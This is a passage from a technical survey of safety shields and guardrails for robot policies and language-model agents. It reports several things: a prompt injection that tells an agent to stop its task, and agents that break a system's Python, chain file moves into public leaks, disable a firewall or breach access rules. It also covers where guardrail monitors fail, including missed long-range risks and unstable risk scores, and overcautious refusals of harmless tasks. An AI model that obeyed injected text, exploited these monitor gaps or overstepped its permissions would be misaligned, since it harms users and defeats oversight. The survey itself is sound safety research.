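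This weakens the case that ranking is the decisive ability, at least for π0.5, the only policy in this comparison. A shield that checks the first proposal and lifts the gripper if the check fails resembles Bastani's model predictive shielding, with a very short backup manoeuvre. It still has to predict whether the chunk is unsafe and whether lifting would be better. Lifting the gripper differs more from the first chunk than the policy's chunks usually differ from one another, so choosing between the two might be easier for a learned model. Bolla tested learned models only on ranking the policy's chunks.

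The exact simulator is also too slow for a working robot, which needs a new decision every 0.25 seconds. On a computer with eight virtual processors, a check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average if the first chunk was safe and 5 to 8 seconds if it wasn't. The method requires a simulator that can restore a saved state exactly, and exact restoration failed on two other benchmarks. All the results come from one researcher's simulations, and the tests of learned models used only LIBERO. The gains from the exact simulator are the firmer finding because they appeared with three policies and several sets of tasks, whereas some of the figures for learned models and position errors are based on a few dozen decisions or fewer.

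### Systems that score proposals with a learned model

Other researchers report that learned scores do improve a policy's choices. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to estimate the probability that each chunk is valid. If the probability is below 0.275, the policy proposes another chunk, up to a limit of five. If none passes, the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted advantage, which is how much better a chunk does than the policy usually does from the same state.

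The training labels also come from this advantage, with a penalty for chunks that come shortly before a failure such as a collision or a dropped object. Because the advantage subtracts the value of the current state, it reflects the chunk's own effect more than a plain failure label does. By contrast, *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) labels every chunk in a run with the outcome of the whole run, so a harmless chunk counts as bad if the robot fails later.

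On a separate test set, the network caught 98% of the invalid chunks and wrongly rejected 5% of the valid ones. These figures pool chunks from many situations, so, like a pooled AUROC, they don't show whether the network can rank the chunks of a single decision. The complete runs provide better evidence. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 10,000 runs each, the network raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%, while picking at random from five chunks gave no consistent improvement. If the network had recognised only dangerous situations, its replacements would have been no better than random ones, so it must have learned something about the chunks themselves. Sun and colleagues measured task success, but not how often the robot broke a safety rule. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, and the checks and extra proposals together raised the average time per step from 0.61 to 1.10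 seconds.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, measured collisions as well. Their world model predicts the latent that would follow each of 16 candidate action chunks. Other networks estimate progress and collision risk, and a combined score ranks the chunks. A separate check, which does not use learned components, then removes any chunk that would exceed a joint limit or hit a mapped obstacle, whatever its score.

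The collision estimate has a pooled AUROC of 0.88. Without information about the action it still reaches 0.84, so most of its accuracy comes from recognising dangerous situations, as with Bolla's critics. Zhong and colleagues had planned an offline test of whether the top-ranked chunk really leads to fewer collisions than the policy's first choice, but they didn't carry it out. They did run complete systems on LIBERO-10, with 600 runs each:

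| System | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no shield | 54% | 18% |
| Fixed check only | 55% | 4% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Learned ranking and fixed check | 62% | 3% |
| Random choice and fixed check | 31% | 7% |
| Best actual outcome and fixed check | 74% | 1% |

Learned ranking alone halved the collisions, which suggests that the score helps choose between chunks. But the candidates were more varied than Bolla's. They could come from a VLA policy, a planner or a library of ready-made movements, so a model could improve results a lot just by avoiding the less suitable sources. Random choice did poorly, which fits this explanation. The fixed check reduced collisions much more than ranking did, and adding ranking to the check lowered them only from 4% to 3%. The full system's task success was 3 points higher than that of ranking alone,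 but this difference could be due to chance.

At most moments, a policy's proposals are nearly identical, and the choice among them matters only at a few points, such as just before a grasp. This shortage of informative decisions also limited Bolla's critics. In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) address it by giving more weight in training to moments when the policy's internal representations of 32 proposals differ more. To check this measure of disagreement, they simulated the alternatives from 500 saved states. Disagreement correlated at 0.49 with how much the best choice would have improved the chance of success.

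On RoboCasa tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 43.1% of runs with its first proposal and in 44.1% with one chosen at random from 16. Choosing with a scoring network that weighted all moments equally raised success to 50.6%, and weighting them unequally raised it to 54.7%. On four tasks with a real robot arm, success rose from 58.3% to 65.6% with equal weights and to 71.9% with unequal weights. Choosing proposals by a learned score can therefore make task completion more likely. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the chosen proposals were also safer, and Bolla notes that the study of safety rankings didn't test their method.

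## Safety rules given at run time as an image or in words

The shields described so far have a fixed definition of failure, such as a spill, a collision or a bystanding object moving more than 5 mm. A robot that follows instructions will face rules its designers did not foresee, and a new rule can make a safe motion harmful. For example, a robot serving a guest a cup of water should grip the handle to keep its fingers out of the water, but if the handle is oily, the cup may slip from that grip. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for users to give new rules while the robot is running, as an image or in words, without retraining the shield each time.

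### A picture of what to avoid

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the latent safety filter to a robot arm that sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. The user supplies an image of an outcome to prevent, such as chocolates in a particular area, and the filter measures how similar the current situation is to that image.

Raw latents are a poor basis for this comparison because they also reflect details that have nothing to do with the rule. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network, the failure projector, to give situations similar outputs when the objects are in similar positions. The margin function becomes

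l(z; c) = −sim(p(z), p(c))

Here z is the current latent, c is the latent of the user's image and p is the projector. The similarity sim ranges from −1 to 1. A situation counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.6, for example, the failure set contains every situation with a similarity of at least 0.6.

The designers use conformal calibration to set δ. They collect pairs of images that should count as the same failure, then choose δ so that a new pair of this kind passes the similarity test with a given probability, usually 90% on the real arm. Raising this probability to 99% enlarges the failure set, so the arm keeps the chocolates further from the forbidden area.

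The critic and the backup policy still learn from the safety equation, but they also take c as an input. Each simulated run uses a random recorded image as the outcome to avoid, so a single safety value covers many possible rules.

Changing δ requires no new training. Suppose the margins along the best available path are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.3. The safety value depends on the smallest, −0.5, which is acceptable if δ is −0.6 but not if δ is −0.4. Agrawal and colleagues prove that δ can also be changed without retraining when the safety equation is discounted. But the proof assumes an exact safety value and the calibration covers only the similarity score, so neither accounts for errors in the critic.

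They first tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay at least 0.5 m from a given position. The filters with a fixed rule only had to protect the centre of the area, while the others received 50 different rules:

| Filter | Unsafe states called safe | Runs in which the backup policy avoided failure |
|---|---|---|
| True state, fixed rule | 3% | 96% |
| True state, any rule | 5% | 99% |
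| Images, fixed rule | 4% | 91% |
| Images, any rule (AnySafe) | 8% | 92% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48% | 84% |

AnySafe's backup policy did as well as the one for a fixed rule, but its critic missed twice as many unsafe states as the fixed-rule critic. The projector was needed to measure similarity, but it discards the car's heading. When the critic and the backup policy received only projected latents, the backup policy avoided failure in 50% of runs.

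Agrawal and colleagues also calibrated the filter for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively, so the threshold controlled the distance. The car still entered the circle in 8% to 12% of runs.

For the real arm, AnySafe recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden areas and replayed them with its filter switched on. The chocolates were in the forbidden area in less than 2% of the recorded states. Three ordinary latent filters, each trained for one area, did worse because many of the images showed areas that matched none of the three. In one case, the forbidden area lay between two of the trained ones, and only AnySafe's filter detected the danger.

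AnySafe works only with images like those in the world model's training data, and the projector needs detailed similarity labels. These labels also limit what a user can forbid with an image. In the sweeping task they compare positions, so a user can choose where the chocolates must not go but cannot use a picture of a crushed chocolate to forbid crushing.

### A rule in a sentence

A safety rule given in words can name the object it applies to. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a critic and a backup policy that receive a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The encoder, taken from the VLA policy π0.5, combines the sentence with two camera images and the arm's position.

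In one simulated task, an arm had to move a block past objects while avoiding one or two specified in a sentence. Without a filter, the arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of 50 scenes. A single filter reduced this to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Separate filters, one per object, led to more collisions (56%) than the single filter, but also more successes (54%). In a table-wiping task, collisions occurred in 58% of scenes with separate filters, 72% with the single filter and 84% with no filter.

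Even when the filter for the block task received the exact position of every object, the arm hit a forbidden object in 46% of scenes, so difficulty reading the images cannot fully explain these results.

The filter responded to the wording. In a test where the controller drove the arm straight at an object, the arm hit the object in 26% of runs when the sentence named it and in 74% when it did not. With objects new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the sentence made much less difference.

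Tabbara and colleagues trained the critic using exact distances from the simulator. They had hoped that vision-language models (language models that also accept images) could supply the failure labels for any rule. They tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 harmless ones. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of the failures, although it wrongly flagged just 5% of the harmless images. Two models classified every image as safe.

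### Turning motor commands into descriptions

Judging an action before the robot carries it out is even harder for a vision-language model. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a plan has 64 steps, each a list of numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. These numbers don't show what the gripper will touch. The same plan may grip a cup by the handle or knock it over, depending on where the cup stands. To tell which will happen, the model has to work out the geometry and the contact forces, but its training on text and ordinary images includes few motor commands.

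Wu and colleagues therefore leave the prediction to a world model. Their system, FOREWARN, chooses a plan in four steps:

1. A diffusion policy proposes 100 plans, which the system groups into six.
2. A Dreamer world model predicts the latents that would follow each of the six.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
4. The same model reads the six descriptions and the user's instruction, and picks a plan.

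The third step requires training because the vision-language model has never received the world model's latents as input. Wu and colleagues replaced the image encoder of a Llama model with the world model and added a layer that converts latents into the model's input format. They then trained it on human-written descriptions of recorded runs.

The table shows how often a description matched what really happened, averaged over a task with a cup and one with a bag of crisps:

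| Model and input | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| FOREWARN, predicted latents | 82% |
| FOREWARN, latents from the real outcome | 85% |
| Llama trained on the same descriptions, motor commands and current image | 37% |
| GPT-4o, predicted images | 35% |
| GPT-4o, images of the real outcome | 52% |

Training on the descriptions was not enough without a world model. Outcomes were also hard to describe, not just to predict. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, misdescribed about half of them even when it received the real images.

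Wu and colleagues then let each system control a real arm in 20 runs per task. A third task was to put a fork in a bowl. They also changed the instructions so that a different grip became the right one. The cup now had oil on its handle, for instance, and the robot had to hold the bag securely instead of protecting the crisps. The table shows success rates for the cup, the bag and the fork:

| How the robot chose a plan | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
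|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30 / 20 / 10% | 50 / 40 / 30% |
| Llama without a world model | 40 / 20 / 20% | 30 / 50 / 20% |
| World model and success classifier | 80 / 70 / 70% | 0 / 10 / 20% |
| World model and Llama, no descriptions | 80 / 40 / 50% | 30 / 40 / 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80 / 70 / 70% | 80 / 70 / 60% |

With familiar instructions, a simple classifier on top of the world model did as well as FOREWARN. When the instruction changed, the classifier kept choosing the oily handle, because it had learned one definition of success and did not receive the instruction. The fourth system received the instruction but chose directly from the latents, and it also did badly after the change. The written descriptions therefore seem to let the model apply a new rule.

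### When the forecast or the judgment is wrong

Wu and colleagues also used these systems as monitors that label a single plan a success or a failure, which is closer to a shield's task. They checked each stage separately on 20 plans per task. The averages for the cup and the bag under new instructions show what happens when one stage fails:

| System | Forecast correct | Description correct | Reasoning correct | Final verdict correct |
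|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 78% | 80% | 88% | 75% |
| World model and success classifier | 78% | – | 15% | 23% |
| Llama without a world model | – | 35% | 95% | 58% |

The classifier's forecasts were good, but its verdicts were less accurate than chance because the new instructions had reversed what counted as success. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, lists generalisation beyond the training data as one of the factors a learned judge's credibility depends on.

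Llama without a world model had the opposite fault, reasoning well about descriptions that were mostly wrong. It rejected 95% of the bad plans but approved only 12% of the good ones, so a shield built on it would block nearly every plan.

Some forecasting errors don't make the verdict wrong. For the cup with the familiar instruction, FOREWARN's verdict was right for 90% of plans, although its forecast was right for only 80%. For example, if the forecast shows the gripper missing the cup but the gripper actually knocks it over, "failure" is still the right verdict.

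Wu and colleagues name imprecise forecasts as FOREWARN's main source of failure. The vision-language model receives only the forecast, so it may accurately describe a safe grip that will never happen. Under new instructions, FOREWARN missed about 22% of the bad plans. It has no check on the forecast itself. Such a check, like UNISafe's measure of disagreement, might catch some of these cases.

FOREWARN is also slow. It takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan that lasts about 4.3 seconds, and writing and comparing descriptions takes all but 0.1 of those 3.7 seconds. It has no backup policy and relies on at least one of the six plans being good.

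### Unclear instructions and unstated goals

A follow-up by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, adds the option "none of the above" and lets the robot ask questions. It addresses errors where the vision-language model places too much confidence in one reading of an unclear instruction.

Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every proposed plan uses the right-hand hole. A model that has to choose directly will tend to pick one of these plans. Yuan and colleagues first ask the model for the possible meanings and their probabilities, then for how well each option fits each meaning:

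P(option) = sum over meanings of P(option | meaning) × P(meaning)

If the model gives a 90% probability that the user is right-handed, "right-hand hole" gets 0.9 and "none of the above" gets 0.1. Conformal calibration sets a cutoff, and the robot keeps every option above it. With a cutoff of 0.08, both options remain, so the robot asks the user. If only one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to guide the arm, and the policy later learns from the corrections.

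When a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, FOREWARN carried out a wrong plan in 40% of 20 runs with ambiguous instructions, compared with 10% for the new method. The new method completed 65% of the runs, compared with 50% for FOREWARN, and rightly asked for help in the remaining 25%. Its calibration aims to keep all the correct options in at least 85% of cases, but this guarantee holds only if the forecasts and descriptions are correct.

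Sometimes nobody states the goal. *VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a person's actions through a camera they wear and raises an alarm before an accident. Picking up a knife is normal for someone preparing food but dangerous for someone threatening another person. One vision-language model infers the person's goal and predicts their next actions. A smaller one, trained on examples based on 32 written safety rules, judges each action given that goal.

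Hu and colleagues tested VLESA on 189 AI-generated videos based on real injury reports. With three predicted actions per moment, it raised the alarm in 67% of videos at the exact frame human raters had marked. The figure was 28% when a general model without special training judged the actions. Every video contained a hazard, so this test does not measure false alarms. In a separate test on single actions, the trained judge wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. One flagged action is enough to trigger the alarm, so if the errors were independent, three safe predictions would cause a false alarm about 27% of the time.

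Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong goal leads to wrong safety judgments. If the first model mistakes a threat for cooking, the second may approve the knife, even if its judgment is correct for that goal.

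## Language-model agents that predict the consequences of their actions

FOREWARN needed a world model to turn motor commands into something a language model could judge. Agents that work on a computer don't need this step, because their actions are already text. Such an agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, reading a web page, a file or a screenshot and responding with a click, a command or a call to a tool such as an email program. The same language model or another one can serve as the world model and describe in words what the action will lead to. Researchers in this field usually call the shield a guardrail.

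Despite the familiar format, consequences can be hard to predict because much of the state is invisible to the agent. A page may show a "Share" button but not who can open the folder behind it, and a command's output rarely lists the other programs that depend on the files it changed. The agent can also write any command or message, so nobody can list all the consequences in a table, as one could for the corridor. Harm may also come many steps later. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

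### How SafePred forecasts and replans

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of delayed harm. To get a Python project running, an agent changes the version of Python that the operating system itself uses. The project then works, but package managers and other important services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that judges only the present action would probably accept the change as a harmless upgrade.

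SafePred first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of written rules. It adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. Each step of the run then goes as follows:

1. The world model receives the task, the agent's plan, the rules, the most recent steps, a text version of the screen and the proposed action.
2. It describes how the screen will change, and then the longer-term effect, such as whether the action blocks a later step or is hard to undo.
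3. It lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the world model explains the risk and suggests a safer approach, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

SafePred makes its long-term forecast as a single judgment about the rest of the task instead of simulating one screen after another. Chen and colleagues chose this design because simulated screens drift from reality and because an attacker can change the environment at any point.

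In one run, the agent had to indent a few lines of a program, but a message appeared on the screen with instructions to stop immediately. The message was a prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it to give the agent new instructions. The agent was about to stop when SafePred predicted that the task would fail, listed two broken rules and gave the action a risk score of 0.8. SafePred then instructed the agent to ignore the message and continue.

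### What SafePred's results show about delayed harm

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP, a set of web tasks with prompt injections. GPT-4o operated the computer, and Qwen3-Max made the forecasts. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, also used Qwen3-Max and gave feedback, but judged only the present action. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and the share it completed:

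| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules followed | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, rules followed | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| Rules added to the agent's instructions | 92% | 17% | 89% | 62% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These are large gains, but few of them concern delayed harm. All the WASP attacks count as immediate risks. On OS-Harm, Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. In the other 56 tasks, it followed the rules in 46 without a guardrail and in 55 with SafePred. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for the long-term tasks, but this appears to repeat the overall rate. The other figures imply that the agent completed only 11 long-term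 tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the results on these 44 tasks returned to the level without a guardrail. This fits their explanation that the forecast prevents delayed harm, but the difference is three rule violations and one completed task. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

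The forecast also only slightly improved the judgment of single actions. On recorded steps from WASP, SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advantage in completed tasks is therefore probably due in large part to its advice and replanning.

The quality of the forecasts depends on the language model that makes them. Chen and colleagues also tried two smaller models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, without further training. With their forecasts, the agent followed the rules in 92% to 93% of the OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19% to 23%, about as many as without a guardrail. These models often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. After the 8B model was trained on about 1,400 forecasts from stronger models, the agent followed the rules in 94% of the tasks and completed 23%, a gain of one or two percentage points. The training forecasts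 came from OS-Harm, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would work on new tasks.

Lin and colleagues tested SafePred as a competitor to their own system and found that it caught only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs in four other collections. Each check took 7 to 19 seconds. In Chen and colleagues' own OS-Harm test, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) and roughly tripled the time per task.

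### Other forecasts, from the next screen to the rest of the run

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that operate a phone. It predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, its model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for people. The published scores imply that, when Qwen3-VL operated the phone, SeerGuard reduced the share of risky tasks the agent completed from 43% to 13%. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from none to 17%.

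*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a summary of the rest of the run before it judges the current step. In the paper's example, an agent sets up lighting software that works only with a certain graphics driver, then plans to install a newer driver during a later task. The model should predict that the lighting software will stop working.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state after a tool call and which tools would be dangerous in that state, then removes those tools from the agent's list before the next step. Unsafe states include those from which failure is inevitable, as in the corridor. For instance, an agent with administrator rights might turn off a firewall to keep its connection. Without that tool, the agent may open a single port instead. With GPT-4o as the agent on ToolEmu, a set of simulated tool tasks, SafeMCP raised the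 safety rate from 42% to 99%, while the rate of useful results fell from 25% to 22%.

DreamGuard predicts a latent instead of text, using the same kind of recurrent model as Dreamer. From this latent, it estimates the risk of immediate harm and the risk that has built up over the run. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs from one benchmark, SafetyDrift. DreamGuard stopped 3.7% of new safe runs from SafetyDrift, but 29.4% of safe runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks.

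### Optional and enforced forecasts

Most of these studies compare complete systems, so a better result may come from the forecast, the extra advice or simply more refusals. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate these causes. Their forecasts follow SafePred's method. They compared three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts without a separate world model.
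- **Optional prediction.** The agent can ask for a forecast and decide for itself what to do with it.
- **Enforced prediction.** A gate checks the proposed actions and blocks those with too high a predicted risk. The agent then has to propose another action, which the gate checks again.

Four language models acted as the agent, and each also made its own forecasts. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which deducts points when an agent oversteps its permissions or passes on information it shouldn't. The table shows the safety score and the task-completion score, both out of 100, for no, optional and enforced prediction:

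| Acting model | Safety: none / optional / enforced | Completion: none / optional / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Enforced prediction raised the safety score of all four models, though Gemini's gain was small. Qwen's score without prediction varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three measurements, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance. Optional prediction did not consistently help. Qwen's safety score fell, and it also fell when Gemini or DeepSeek made the forecasts, so this decline is probably real.

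One reason is that the agents asked for a forecast in only 25% to 47% of the digital runs. When they did ask, they usually changed their next action, but few of these changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The world model predicted no risk, and the agent treated this as confirmation and filed the report. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule in that run.

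The other environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the agent both completed the task and passed the safety checks. With enforced prediction, this share rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM, and hardly changed for the other two models. When prediction was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never used it, yet its share was 5.5 percentage points lower than in the setting without prediction, so differences of this size can arise without any forecast.

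In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its forecast still mentioned the live strip. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. The world model's forecasts identified the danger both times, but its estimates of how serious it was were unstable.

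Enforced prediction used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Every check repeats the rules and the history of the run, and every blocked action leads to another proposal and check.

### Missed risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven language models on recorded runs. The models had to predict whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. On the digital tasks, the later action was at most five actions ahead.

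They measured accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, and recall, the share of risky actions that the model recognised. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags three of these and nothing else. It is right about 93 actions, so its accuracy is 93%, but its recall is 30%. In several of the tested models, recall dropped sharply for actions beyond the present one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate the environments agents work in, kept a comparatively steady recall when it judged the later action directly.

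This test is harder than a shield's task in one respect, because judging a later action requires the model to predict what the agent will do in between, while a shield has to determine whether the agent can still avoid harm. A shield that checks every step also has another chance to stop the later action. Poor long-range recall matters most when an early action is hard to undo, as with the Python upgrade.

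JANUS shows a similar limit even though its model was trained to look ahead. Most of the protection depended on evidence that appeared after the first quarter of a run. Across three benchmarks, attacks or unsafe plans succeeded in 43% of cases without a guardrail, 28% when the model was given only the first quarter of each run, and 7% when it was given all the steps up to the decision.

### Forecasts with the wrong content

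To find out whether the agents used what the forecasts said, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the enforced setting. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The gate still used the world model's real verdict. In another version, they reversed the verdict and the advice, so the gate blocked actions that the world model considered safe and admitted those it considered risky. The results for Qwen on the digital tasks were:

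| Forecast | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Real verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and advice | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed forecasts gave the highest safety score because most actions are harmless. If the world model predicts that 19 of 20 proposed actions are safe, a reversed gate blocks those 19. An agent that does almost nothing loses few points for breaking rules. With reversed forecasts, Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

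A safety score can therefore rise through blocking alone, which may explain part of the gain from ordinary forecasts. Blocking alone can't explain all of Qwen's gain, since normal enforced prediction raised its safety score by 8.3 points and lowered completion by only 1.2. A gate that blocked at random would probably have lowered completion far more.

The version with unrelated text is weaker evidence against forecasting than it may appear, because the gate still used the real verdict. For Qwen, the explanation mainly helped the agent find another way to finish the task. Gemini's safety score fell when the explanation was missing or unrelated, so Gemini did use it.

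JANUS provides evidence that the content of a forecast can matter for safety. When Xiong and colleagues removed the summary of the future from their trained model, the average success rate of attacks and unsafe plans rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. The rate fell from 7.2% to 5.2% when they instead supplied a summary of what actually happened next. The increase after removing the summary may exaggerate its benefit, because the model had been trained to judge with one.

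The summaries may also have helped because training rewarded them both for matching the real future and for leading to a correct safety judgment. When training rewarded only matching the future, the rate was 14.5%, and the agent completed 35% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks instead of 68%. Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose models were not trained to make their forecasts useful for a decision.

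### Running the action in a copy

In the last row of the table, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The system carried out the proposed action in the copy and applied the available safety checks to the result. The gate then allowed or blocked the action in the original environment. Like the exact simulator in Bolla's robot tests, the sandbox removes errors in predicting the next state.

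Using the sandbox instead of the ordinary forecast did not improve Qwen's results. GLM's scores also changed little, and its safety score fell from 74.5 to 73.8. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion score rose slightly. Wrong forecasts were therefore probably a serious problem for Gemini, but not the main problem for Qwen or GLM.

Violations remained for all three models. Zhao and colleagues point out that a correct result for one action doesn't make the whole run safe, because the agent may ignore that result in later decisions. Gaps in the safety checks may also cause violations. For example, a copy in which an agent has just moved a confidential file may look harmless because the file has no public link yet.

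Sandboxes are also limited to what a program can copy, such as a folder or a database. A program can't copy the recipient of an email or another company's server, so a shield still has to predict how an action will affect them.

### Written rules and past runs

Some agent shields use formal logic instead of forecasting in words. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from laws and company policies and translate them into temporal logic, the formal language that Alshiekh and colleagues used for their shields. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent selects the rules for that kind of action, then uses tools and program code to establish the relevant facts, such as whether the user has given permission.

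Each rule has a weight, because some rules matter more than others and the extraction can make mistakes. ShieldAgent compares two possible situations, one with the action and one without it, while all other facts stay the same. The probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. The shield allows the action if

P(with the action) − P(without the action) ≥ ε

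Suppose the only relevant rule has a weight of 2 and forbids deleting data without the user's confirmation. If the user hasn't confirmed, the situation with the deletion satisfies no rule and gets e⁰ = 1, while the situation without it gets e², or about 7.4. Their probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88. The difference of −0.76 is below a threshold of ε = 0, so the shield blocks the deletion. If the user has confirmed, both situations satisfy the rule, so the difference is zero and the agent can proceed. Control barrier functions inspired this condition, but the condition compares only the two present situations and does not predict the next state.

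ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules in its paper's tests, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. It can also report the rule behind each refusal, so a person can check the decision.

*ProbGuard* (2025), first published as *Pro2Guard*, calculates the probability that the current run will eventually reach a violation. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The designers choose a few facts that matter for safety, and each combination of these facts is a state. The method then estimates from recorded runs how often each state leads to each other state.

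For example, suppose a household robot has turned on a stove. While the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off next in 90% of cases and leaves the room in 10%. While it is away, it returns in 60% of cases, and in 40% something catches fire. If p is the probability of an eventual fire with the robot in the kitchen and q the probability with the robot away, then

p = 0.1 · q and q = 0.4 + 0.6 · p

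The solution is p ≈ 0.04 and q ≈ 0.43. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the monitor would intervene when the robot leaves the kitchen, before anything burns. Because the calculation covers the whole future, it needs no fixed horizon. A statistical bound limits how far the learned chain may be from the true one, given the number of recorded runs. *ProbGuard* covers household robots, where its checks add less than 50 milliseconds, and self-driving cars, where they add about 100 milliseconds.

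The Python upgrade shows how differently these methods depend on what their designers provide:

| Method | When it would stop the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Forecast in words | The language model knows which services depend on the system's Python and gives the damage a high enough risk score |
| Sandbox | The safety checks in the copy test the services that stop working |
| Explicit rules | A policy forbids changes to system software |
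| Probabilities from past runs | Similar upgrades caused harm in the recorded runs, and the chosen facts distinguish them from harmless ones |

Only the forecast in words could catch this harm without a specific rule, test or earlier accident. An explicit rule is likely to be more reliable for a danger that someone has already written down, such as making a confidential file public. The shield then only has to check whether the file is confidential and the link is public, and it gives the same result each time, whereas the world model's result for the kettle changed between attempts.

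## Estimating the chance of failure directly from images

Most of the shields described so far predict an action's outcome and then evaluate the prediction. A neural network can instead learn to estimate the probability of failure directly from recent camera images. It doesn't have to predict details irrelevant to safety, and a faulty forecast can't distort its estimate. But it has to learn both how the system moves and what counts as harm from labelled outcomes alone.

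### One network or a forecast first

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compares the two approaches on three systems that a neural network controls from camera images. A simulated racing car has to stay on its track, a simulated cart has to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small real car has to stay in the right-hand lane. Each predictor uses recent images to predict whether the system will be safe a fixed number of steps later.

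Four of the predictors were single networks that went straight from images to a verdict. The other four used a world model to forecast future latents and then classified the forecast. The table shows the best F1 score, in percent, of any single network and of any forecasting predictor:

| System (steps ahead) | Shortest horizon | Middle horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (60, 120, 180) | 88.0 / 94.6 | 80.9 / 89.4 | 75.1 / 79.0 |
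| Cart and pole (10, 20, 30) | 99.7 / 99.7 | 94.5 / 99.1 | 95.2 / 95.2 |
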